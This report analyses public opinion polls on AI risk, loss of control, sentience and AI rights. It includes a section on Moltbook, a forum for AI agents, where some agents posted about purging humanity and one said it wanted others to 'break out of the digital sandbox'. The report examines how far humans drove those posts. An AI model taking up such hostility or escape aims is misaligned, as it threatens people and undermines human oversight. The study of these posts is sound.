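In the October Ipsos poll, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of any other outcome. 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of growing economic inequality. Far more people worried about dependence on AI and job losses than about extinction, much as more people in Britain worried about obsolescence than about an uprising.

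AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time in 2026. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI damaging the environment, replacing people at work and harming personal relationships also made the top 25. None of these five fears is about AI turning against people. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so the incidents can't explain them.

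Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, concludes from the ranking that people fear AI more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis. The ranking alone doesn't support this, because neighbouring fears on a long list may differ by only a point or two. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

The poll for *The Argument* is more revealing because it also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI. According to the title of Jain's article, a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care, which is unfair to them, since an issue can matter to someone without being in her top two. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely and 25% thought so without listing AI as a top issue, so about 2% did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction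 therefore listed AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73 points). Rounding makes these ratios rough, but voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to call it a top issue.

People who firmly expected to die this way would surely behave differently. Some respondents may think extinction is centuries off, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have had no view until the pollster asked. The 17% who told Public First that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity probably include people from each of these groups, along with a few who chose that answer because it was the most dramatic.

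### A Russian poll on losing control

Russian Field, a polling firm, and the science magazine *Naked Science* surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online between November 3 and 6, 2026. They asked whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control over AI real", 2026) reports that more than 60% called the fears justified, although the 18% who said "definitely" and the 41% who said "rather" add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to answer.

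The Russian question offers both sides, so it is less affected by people who tend to agree with whatever they read. It also asks directly about loss of control, as did the Yahoo News poll of October 2025, in which 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The similar totals don't mean the two countries agree, since people can consider a fear justified even if they think the event is unlikely.

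In Russia, 49% of people aged 18 to 29 called the fears justified, and the share rose with each age group to 68% among those over 60. In Britain, age had made almost no difference to how many people expected an uprising to affect them. In the American poll by Ipsos, younger adults were gloomier about AI in general, with 65% of those under 30 calling it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Young people may dislike what AI is doing to their prospects without thinking it will escape human control, but no one in these polls was asked about both.

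## How people describe a threatening AI in their own words, in the United States and abroad

Open questions let people name a danger themselves, if any comes to mind, instead of rating one they are given, as in polls about extinction or loss of control. In July 2019, researchers from Google and Ipsos asked 10,005 people in eight countries what "feelings or emotions" came to mind when they heard the phrase "Artificial Intelligence". The researchers didn't define AI, so people answered based on whatever idea of it they already had. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers.

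### Four themes in eight countries

Coders read each answer in its original language and gave it one or more of 92 labels, such as "Helpful", "Job loss" or "AI takes over". Kelley and colleagues then sorted 44 of the labels into four themes. The other 48 covered answers that expressed no feeling (just "computer", for example), made no sense or were too varied to group. The table gives the percentage of respondents whose answers touched on each theme. The rows add up to more than 100% because one answer could touch on several.

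| Country | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 17 | 9 | 31 | 22 | 38 |
| Canada | 14 | 9 | 33 | 21 | 39 |
| United States | 15 | 7 | 30 | 19 | 42 |
| France | 10 | 11 | 31 | 20 | 39 |
| South Korea | 6 | 19 | 14 | 38 | 31 |
| Brazil | 23 | 14 | 21 | 34 | 25 |
| India | 36 | 18 | 9 | 24 | 27 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 11 | 11 | 19 | 41 |

Kelley and colleagues describe Brazil, India and Nigeria as mainly excited and South Korea as the country most likely to stress usefulness. The descriptions of Brazil and South Korea hold only if one ignores the Futuristic column, which is the largest for both countries. In Brazil, excitement leads worry by 2 points, which is little more than chance could produce.

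Another problem is that the Futuristic theme includes the label "Skynet or Terminator". Someone who answered only "Terminator" would count as Futuristic and not as Worrying, though they may well have been afraid. Most of the 38% of South Koreans whose answers counted as Futuristic probably weren't thinking of a threatening AI, since South Koreans often wrote about AI assistants and home automation.

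Kelley and colleagues don't report how many answers received the label "AI takes over". The label belongs to the Worrying theme, along with labels for surveillance, job loss and human laziness, so its share can't be higher than the figure in the Worrying column. For Canada that limit is 33%, which is too high to be very informative. The limit for India is more useful, since at least nine in ten respondents there did not bring up a takeover, unless they did so only by naming a film. But the Indian sample was 70% male with an average age of 30, and respondents on Indian online panels are known for giving answers meant to please.

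Some people described a rebellion. A Canadian worried about AI "getting smart enough to take over and control us", and a Brazilian feared that an AI would "become too autonomous and turn against us". Kelley and colleagues chose these quotations as illustrations, so the quotations don't show how common the idea was. Others described misuse, including a Nigerian who feared "someone using it for evil purposes". One Brazilian cited the Boeing 737 Max, whose software had contributed to two fatal crashes. That example is closer to an indifferent machine than to the hostile machines in films.

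### Why 342 Americans rejected a statement about extinction

Few people think of AI when researchers ask what might end humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI, according to the think tank Rethink Priorities. In a 2023 poll that supplied a list of causes, about 17% selected AI or robots. A list can prompt people to choose risks they had never considered, which may explain some of the difference. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause from a list, and 4% picked AI while 42% picked nuclear war.

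Yet most Americans agree that the risk deserves attention once they read about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. From a poll the following month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Respondents also estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The mean estimate was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%.

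Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which 1,101 new respondents explained their answers. The researchers coded the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. An explanation could contain more than one reason. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 123 |
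| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 |

The most common reason people gave for disagreeing with the statement was that other problems are higher priorities, which doesn't mean denying that AI could kill everyone. Many objected to the comparison in the statement, like the respondent who wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", and someone with that view might still support strict regulation. Others named climate change, especially in the younger half of the sample, where 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half.

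The less common reasons show more about the kind of machine people had in mind. Those who expected people to keep control often argued that a program can only follow its programming, and one respondent didn't see why the computer "cannot just be shut off". Others thought AI would have no reason to take over because it has no emotions or consciousness. These are good objections to the kind of AI shown in films, but not to an AI that is indifferent to people, because it could be a threat without having emotions.

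Rethink Priorities suggests that many of these answers rest on misunderstandings. That is fair, but the sample was small and unweighted. The answers also date from 2023. After the incidents of July 2026, fewer people might say that AI does only what its makers program it to do.

The researchers did not code the reasons of people who agreed with the statement, because many just repeated that AI was risky. This leaves a fairly detailed account of why some Americans reject the statement, but hardly any of what the larger number who accept it are imagining.

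### Who starts it, what it wants and how people lose

Newer studies have collected longer answers, but takeover is seldom their main subject. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) collected the fears and hopes of 330 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, and compared them with the views of 100 influential people in AI. They concluded that the public "fears AI getting out of control", while the influential people emphasise regulation. "Out of control" could describe either an uprising or an unregulated industry.

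Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had more ordinary concerns. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with users in 159 countries in December 2025. EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* reports that their top concern was unreliable output (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). A secondary summary, AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, puts malicious use at 13.0% and existential risk at only 6.7%.

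The low figure for existential risk is hard to generalize to the public, because people who are terrified of AI are less likely to use Claude and even less likely to sit down for an interview with an AI. But the interviews suggest that when regular users can choose the topic, they talk about mistakes and jobs far more than about the end of humanity.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) draws instead on what chatbot users post online. One person was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' warnings about AI, and panicked about dying young. Others predicted that humans would "die out from AI" or live under total technological domination. These posts fall under the study's theme of autonomy and control, which also includes people asking whether their embarrassing chats would ever disappear, so a count of posts about "control" would be a poor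 measure of fear of rebellion.

The table shows how much of a story people tell in three of these studies. "Blank" means the quoted answers don't include that part of the story.

| Part of the story | Eight countries, 2019 | Americans who rejected the CAIS statement, 2023 | Chatbot users' posts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | AI that has become too smart or autonomous | Nobody, because people program AI and can switch it off | Blank |
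| What the AI wants | Control over people, for reasons left blank | Nothing, because it has no emotions | Blank |
| Whether it has a body | Sometimes a robot, often blank | No, which two people found reassuring | Blank |
| How people lose | Blank | They don't | They die out or live under domination, by means left blank |

The respondents who fear AI don't say why or how it would take over. The sceptics are more specific, probably because Rethink Priorities asked them for reasons, while Kelley and colleagues asked for feelings. Someone who writes "robot overlords" in a survey may have a detailed scenario in mind or none, and only a follow-up question could show which. The missing detail doesn't prove that people haven't thought about it, but it makes it risky to assume that those who fear a takeover picture the kind that researchers worry about.

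### Is fear of robots Western?

According to a popular theory, fear of robot revolt is peculiar to the West, and the Japanese feel at ease with robots. The usual evidence comes from popular culture. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill nearly everyone, and *The Terminator* has a similar plot. Japan's most famous robot is Astro Boy, whom Osamu Tezuka began drawing in the early 1950s. He is a child hero who protects people, and supporters of the theory argue that children who grow up with him learn to think of robots as friends.

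The argument depends heavily on the choice of works. Tezuka also drew *Metropolis* (1949), in which robots revolt, and American children grow up with R2-D2 and WALL-E. Even a fair selection would show only what people watch, not what they believe.

The surveys give the Western half of the theory some support. In the eight-country study, 30% to 33% of Australians, Canadians, Americans and French people expressed worry, compared with 9% to 21% in the other four countries. Kelley and colleagues also cite the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which people in Asia viewed AI more favourably than people in Western countries did. But these results concern worry or favourability in general, so the Western figures could reflect dislike of surveillance as well as fear of a revolt.

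Wealth may explain some of the pattern. Among people who had heard of AI, 37% to 51% in Brazil, India and Nigeria expected it to be mostly good for society, compared with 18% to 23% in the richer countries. South Korea, at 23%, was much closer to France than to India. Only 8% of South Koreans expected AI to be mostly bad, a smaller share than in the Western countries, but 61% thought it would weaken personal relationships, the highest share in any of the eight countries.

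People outside the countries usually considered Western also fear losing control of AI. The Brazilian who expected AI to turn against people is one example, and 59% of Russians in the November 2026 poll considered fears of AI escaping human control justified. Whether Brazil and Russia count as Western is debatable, which is another weakness of the theory.

Japan was not among the eight countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed the use of AI in child-rearing and personal care. If Astro Boy had taught people in Japan to trust robots, one would expect them to be more accepting of these uses. The finding counts against a general ease with robots, but people can oppose these uses without expecting AI to rebel. To test the theory, researchers would have to ask people in Japan and in several Western countries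 the same question about rebellion.

### Moltbook: posts about revolt, and who was behind them

Moltbook is an online forum, similar to Reddit, where AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to watch. It opened on January 28, 2026. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Owners typically give their agents simple personality traits and tell them to join the site (Fortune, 2026).

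Within days, agents had claimed to be conscious and to be planning a "total purge" of humanity, according to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*. One post began, "For too long, humans used us as slaves", as quoted in Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Inside the New Social Media Platform for AI Agents* (2026). This supplies the motive that survey respondents leave blank, and it is much the same motive as in *R.U.R.*

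Commentators disagreed about Moltbook. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Leif Weatherby, writing in The New York Times, saw no threat of an uprising and thought that everything on the site "is just words", according to The Week's *Moltbook*. Dhruv Batra had seen a similar reaction in 2017. His team at Facebook adjusted its negotiating chatbots because their private language was no use for negotiating with people, but newspapers suggested that the company had shut them down because they had gone rogue, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026).

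There is much less evidence about ordinary readers. YouScan, a company that sells social media analysis, classified 87% of online mentions of Moltbook as neutral and described Americans as more anxious than people elsewhere. Mentions are a poor guide to belief, because the software may classify an alarming headline shared without comment as neutral, and it misses people who are alarmed but don't post.

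People certainly influenced many of the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how many. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. An owner who tells it to post at other times makes the intervals less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a result above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between.

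The first anti-human post came from an agent that scored 0.881, in the unclear range. Li nonetheless attributes such posts mainly to people, because they fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. This inference is shaky because Li also writes that the scheduled agents needed no manual reconnection and resumed before people did, which contradicts the claim that owners had to reconnect them. Every other viral theme also became rarer, including the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own instructions. Anti-human posts may have declined simply because people tired of the joke.

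Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Li cites an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, which found that people could post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Li also found 118 identical posts with the slogan "No more humans", all from agents that posted at highly irregular times, and classed them as spam.

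Anti-human posts were rare, making up 0.43% of posts, or about one in 230, before the shutdown. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment on the site. The agents also had little of the back-and-forth that any real conspiracy would require. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment.

A timing test can't show how much of what the agents posted came from them rather than their owners, because an owner can write hostility into an agent's personality and then leave it to post on schedule. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of the people behind such agents, six participants passed a set of questions to their agents. One agent replied that it posted to make others "want to break out of the digital sandbox". If its owner had given it that aim, the test would still have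 classed its posts as autonomous as long as they were regular.

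## A repeated American survey on sentient AI: respect, subservience and threat

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey covers what AI might do to people, as the polls and interviews described so far do, but also what people may do to AI. The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded group that studies attitudes to animals and to AI systems that seem to have minds, has used it to ask American adults mostly the same questions since 2021.

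*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines that wave with two surveys from 2023, totaling 3,500 respondents. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) adds a wave from 2024.

| Survey | Dates | Adults | Main theme |
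|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 wave | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | How people should treat sentient AI |
| 2023 wave | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | How people should treat sentient AI |
| 2023 supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | The risks and safety of AI |
| 2024 wave | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | How people should treat sentient AI |
| 2024 comparison sample | November–December 2024 | 1,510 | How people should treat sentient AI |

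Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions another wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results from either. The newest figures are therefore almost two years old and predate the incidents of July 2026.

Respondents first read definitions. The researchers defined "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a body, that may exist now or in the future. Examples included robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains. The definition of sentience was the same as Harris and Anthis's. The researchers didn't define "welfare" or "moral circle", a term for the set of beings whose treatment matters morally.

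Before the first wave, the researchers also registered predictions, giving a range for each result that they were 80% confident would contain it. The public showed more moral concern for AI than they predicted, but also saw AI as more of a threat and attributed more mind to it. The median forecaster predicted that 24.4% would support banning sentient AI, and 57.7% did. Nearly every result was higher than predicted, possibly because the forecasters underestimated how readily people agree with survey statements. Two of the four forecasters had also counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as agreement, while the published results include "somewhat agree". The 2021 report compares its results only with the other two forecasters' predictions.

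### Respect, protection and equal weight

Some AIMS statements are about whether an AI's interests matter at all, and others are about whether an AI deserves some of the protections that people have. The 2021 figures below come from Pauketat and colleagues and the 2023 figures from *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*. All are percentages of people who gave an opinion.

| Statement | Year | Agreed | What it tests |
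|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them | 2021 | 81.6 | Counting for something |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 2023 | 71.1 | Counting for something |
| Physically damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 2021 | 67.8 | Counting for something |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 2021 | 48.3 | Counting for something |
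| I support welfare standards that protect sentient AIs | 2021 | 59.0 | Some of the same protections |
| I support granting legal rights to sentient AIs | 2023 | 37.7 | Some of the same protections |
| Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans | 2021 | 80.1 | Who should obey whom |

Most people accept the weak claim when the question is about cruelty, damage or respect. "Respect" is the vaguest of these, because people can treat a flag or a grave with respect without thinking it has interests. Agreement about sadists may partly reflect disapproval of sadists themselves.

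The moral circle result doesn't fit the others. In 2021, 74.9% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.3% agreed that they belong in the moral circle, even though anyone who thinks a sentient AI deserves respect for its own sake has already included it. Either many people didn't understand the term "moral circle", which Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge is possible, or many meant something weaker by "respect".

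In 2021, a majority of respondents supported welfare standards for AI, while 37.2% supported legal rights. Support for legal rights was 37.7% in 2023. People accept welfare standards for farm animals without thinking that a cow has the legal rights a person has, so the gap need not reflect anything specific to AI.

No AIMS item tests the strong claim that equal suffering matters equally in a human and an AI. The closest are two statements that the researchers use to measure substratism. One is that artificial beings never matter as much morally as humans do, and the other is "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to."

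These are very different views. Ingrid, the hypothetical respondent who opposes cruelty to a sentient AI but would spare a human stranger first, would agree with the first statement and reject the second. The index averages the two answers, so she would score in the middle of the scale, with people who are lukewarm about both.

Neither statement specifies that the artificial beings are sentient. A respondent could agree that they always count for less because she assumes they feel nothing, not because she is prejudiced against beings made of silicon. People who scored lower on substratism showed more moral consideration for AI. This is close to true by definition, since someone who thinks people may use artificial beings however they want is unlikely to support welfare standards for them.

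### Can a being deserve respect and still have to obey?

Roughly three-quarters of respondents wanted sentient AI treated with respect, and 80% wanted AI to be subservient. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the subservience statement leaves out the word "sentient". A respondent might want her satellite navigation to follow instructions and also want a sentient AI to be treated with respect.

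Expecting someone to obey also doesn't mean giving them less moral weight. Parents expect a six-year-old to obey, but they don't think her pain counts for less than an adult's. Subservience is a harsher word than obedience, and the researchers took the idea from Bryson's 2010 treatise on robots as slaves. But respondents saw only the one sentence, so AIMS can't show how many of them were thinking of a slave, a child or a vacuum cleaner.

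### What happens to the people with no opinion

Unlike most surveys of attitudes to AI, AIMS lets people answer "No opinion". In 2021 an average of 17% to 18% chose this answer on statements about treating and protecting sentient AI, compared with 4% on statements about animals. The published percentages leave these people out.

Including people with no opinion can reduce a clear majority to just under half. In 2021, 57.7% of people with an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. On average, about 15% of respondents had no opinion on the three statements about bans of this kind. If that average holds for this statement, supporters made up about 49% of all respondents (0.577 × 0.85). By the same method, support for legal rights falls from 37% to about 30%.

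Leaving out people who answered "No opinion" is defensible when comparing supporters with opponents, but misleading if a reader takes the result as the share of all Americans who want something. When the researchers averaged several statements into an index, they instead coded "No opinion" as the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing. That treats someone who has never thought about the subject as if she had considered it and was neutral.

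When the total includes undecided respondents, about 62% of respondents in 2021 agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and about 69% agreed that AIs should be subservient. At least 31% (62 + 69 − 100) must have agreed with both, and the overlap is probably higher.

### Animals come first

Respondents also rated whether animals and the environment deserve to be in the moral circle, and whether their welfare is among the world's most important social issues. They rated sentient AIs well below both. In 2021, whether people were rating AIs, animals or the environment accounted for 24% of the variation in moral circle ratings. The kind of AI, from cleaning robots to digital copies of human brains, accounted for under 5% of the variation in moral concern. The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to distinguish AIs from animals much more sharply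 than one AI from another.

People might still give an AI's pain at least as much weight as a dog's. Most people have seen a dog in pain but doubt that any existing AI can feel it. The statement about social issues also refers to the world "today" and omits the word "sentient" for AI. Someone who thinks no AI is sentient yet should disagree with it, even if she thinks a future AI's suffering would matter as much as her own.

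People who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also gave more to sentient AIs, and vegans gave them more than people who ate meat did. These correlations count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that more for AIs would mean less for animals.

### How much does the word "sentient" matter?

In the 2023 wave, 37.7% supported legal rights for *sentient* AIs, while 26.8% in the 2023 supplement supported them for AIs in general. The figures for respect were 71.1% and 55.7%, respectively. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* treats such gaps as evidence that specifying sentience increases support for treating AI well.

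That is plausible, but it would take an experiment to show it. Researchers would need to randomly show half of one sample the statement with "sentient" and the other half the same statement without it. The two figures instead come from different people, who answered questionnaires with different themes in different months.

A survey's theme may affect its answers a lot. The main survey is about how people should treat sentient AI. The supplement asked about AI risks and safety first and about moral treatment afterwards, according to *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). People therefore judged legal rights for AI shortly after considering whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, which might well have made them less willing to grant those rights.

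Both 2023 surveys used identical wording for a statement supporting a global ban on developing sentience in AI, which gives an idea of how large this effect could be. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports 61.5% support in the main survey and 69.5% in the supplement. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the 8-point gap, so the change of theme, along with a few weeks' difference in timing, seems to have produced it. The gap on legal rights is 11 points.

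I would not subtract one from the other — a theme needn't affect both questions equally.

The difference between "all AIs" and "sentient AIs" also ranged from 2.8 to 18.9 points across statements, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. The word "sentient" probably raises support for some protections, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Agreement bias and the six-month pause

Almost every AIMS statement about protecting AI is worded so that agreeing favours the AI, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read inflate the measured support. The supplement included two checks on questions about slowing AI down, but only one tests for this bias.

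In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. The supplement had two versions of a question about the pause. One described the letter and the fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" behind it, and 69.1% supported a pause. The other described critics who expected AI research to bring enormous benefits, and 65.9% supported one.

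This second version is sometimes called "reversed", but only the argument changed. Both versions ended with a choice to support or oppose a pause, so someone who says "support" to everything would have backed the pause in either one. The 3-point gap shows that a sentence of argument made little difference, but it isn't evidence that agreement bias was small.

The other, better check is in the supplement, where 71.0% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 36.7% agreed with the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". These add up to 107.7%, so some people must have agreed with both. If agreement bias affected the two statements equally, a fairer estimate of support is halfway between 71.0% and 63.3% (100 − 36.7), or about 67%.

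A 4-point correction wouldn't overturn most of the majorities in favor of treating sentient AI well. But the bias may be stronger on these questions than on regulation, because people have thought less about sentient machines. AIMS has no reversed statement, such as "sentient AIs do not deserve respect", that would show whether it is.

### Do people who fear AI care less about it?

In 2021, 64.5% agreed that AIs may be harmful to people in the United States and 69.2% that they may be harmful to future generations. In 2023, 58.7% agreed that "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally". None of these statements mentions rebellion. A person could agree because she expects to lose her job or because a scammer might clone her voice. Because the statements use the word "may", she would also only need to believe that harm is possible.

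Perceived threat from AI rose between 2021 and 2023, while support for protecting sentient AIs fell slightly. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, suggest a possible trade-off in which attention to AI's risks reduces moral consideration for AI. Their data provide little evidence for this. Only nine of 93 comparisons between the two waves were statistically significant, and the decline in support for protections wasn't among them. Moral concern for particular kinds of AI tended to rise, and the increase was significant for animal-like companion robots.

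The supplement has stronger evidence that people who saw more risk and threat in AI tended to show less concern for how AIs are treated and to see less mind in chatbots. Agreement bias would push these correlations in a positive direction, because someone who agrees with everything scores high on both fear and concern. The negative relationship is therefore probably real, at least in that sample.

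But people who showed more concern for AI also trusted it more and felt more positively about it. A general liking for AI could explain the whole pattern, since people who like AI would both fear it less and care more about how others treat it. In that case, frightening someone about AI might not change her view of its interests. Pauketat and colleagues say experiments are needed to test for cause and effect.

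They also write that greater caution was associated with less moral consideration in every AIMS wave, which overstates the 2021 result. In that wave, caution about developing sentient AI was not correlated with moral consideration. More cautious respondents did tend to score lower on two questions about how much AI welfare and advocacy would matter in an imagined future, but those questions are closer to forecasts than to moral views.

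In 2021, at least 24% of respondents thought both that AIs may harm future generations and that sentient AIs deserve respect, since about 62% held each view when the undecided are included in the total. Respondents who wanted AI to be subservient tended to feel more threatened by it in 2021, but in the 2023 supplement, wanting subservience had no clear relationship with either fear or concern.

In 2021, people who often read or watched material about robots and AI scored higher on five of the six measures of moral consideration, so stories about AI don't seem to be linked to hostility toward it, either. Owning an AI device made no significant difference. These results aren't evidence that films create sympathy, because "material" covered everything from films to journal papers, and people who already care about AI may seek it out.

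### Why ban sentient AI?

Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI was 57.7% in 2021, 61.5% in the main 2023 survey and 66% in 2024. The rise from 2021 to 2023 narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The 8-point rise from 2021 to 2024 has a margin of error of between 4 and 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

People could support a ban because they worry that sentient AI would suffer or because they expect it to turn on people. The first worry led the philosopher Thomas Metzinger to call for a moratorium on creating artificial experience, and his proposal partly inspired the AIMS statements.

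The survey didn't ask people why they supported a ban on sentient AI, but fear or general unease looks like a more common motive than concern for the AIs. In 2021, people who felt more threatened were more cautious about developing sentient AI, while people who gave AIs more moral consideration were not. That year, slightly more people supported bans on AI-enhanced humans (63.4%) and robot-human hybrids (64.6%) than on sentient AI. In the 2023 supplement, 62.9% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, whether or not it could feel anything.

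### Who thinks AI is already sentient

In the main 2023 survey, 18.8% of respondents said some existing AI was sentient, including 25.6% of those aged 18 to 35 and 10.7% of those aged 55 or over. In 2021, before ChatGPT, respondents already rated the AIs of the time at about 34 out of 100 for having feelings and 63 for thinking analytically.

The format of the question affects how sceptical people look. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8% of respondents said no and 38.0% weren't sure. When asked how many years it would take, with no "not sure" option, only 10.0% said it would never happen.

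ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made belief in sentient AI much more common. In the 2024 wave, 17% of respondents said sentient AIs exist, 45% said they don't and 38% weren't sure. Some of the 17% probably weren't serious, given the bogus positive answers Pew found on opt-in panels.

### The same questions on two panels

In late 2024, the researchers gave the survey to two samples at the same time. Ipsos supplied one from several online panels, with quotas for age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other came from the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in research studies. Many studies of how people see AI minds recruit participants there.

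| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AIs exist | 17% | 11% |
| Believe that sentient AIs are possible | 35% | 41% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Report no religion, agnosticism or atheism | 22% | 36% |

The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82% of the AIMS items. Prolific's volunteers were more liberal and more familiar with AI, but these and the other traits that Pauketat and colleagues measured accounted for only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern. Based on those traits, the Prolific sample should have scored higher than the Ipsos sample on some other attitudes, but it scored lower. Reweighting a Prolific sample by age, politics or experience with AI would therefore not reliably reproduce the Ipsos results.

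The Prolific sample scored lower than the Ipsos sample on perceived mind, moral concern, support for good treatment, activism, caution and threat. Political differences alone seem unlikely to make a group both less afraid of AI and less concerned for it. Agreeing or giving a high rating raises the score on all six measures, so Prolific's volunteers may have scored lower because they read more carefully and are less inclined to agree with everything. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The Ipsos sample resembles the country more closely, but if the explanation is right, some Ipsos answers may be less accurate.

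Neither sample is a probability sample, so the comparison can't show which figure is closer to what Americans think. It does show that a percentage from one volunteer panel can be off by 9 points or more, even when the panel matches the census on age and sex. Experiments on such panels are more reliable, because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of volunteers. They can still mislead if the volunteers react differently from other people. Pauketat and colleagues give the example of a message in favour of AI welfare that persuades a sample with many vegetarians and non-religious people but not the general public.

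## Which rights and duties people would give an AI

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 37.7% of Americans with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI, but "legal rights" could mean anything from a ban on torture to the right to vote. Two studies, one from 2020 and one from May 2024, have examined specific rights separately.

### Eleven rights in 2020

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 Americans about 11 rights that future robots and AI programs might have. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A repeat survey of 164 people, a sample that matched the US population by gender, age and region, produced much the same ranking of the rights.

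Participants rated each right from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read cards about legal personhood (the status that lets an entity hold legal rights and duties) and rated the rights again. The table gives the average scores.

| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
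| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Pay for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| A nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and facing lawsuits | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Owning assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

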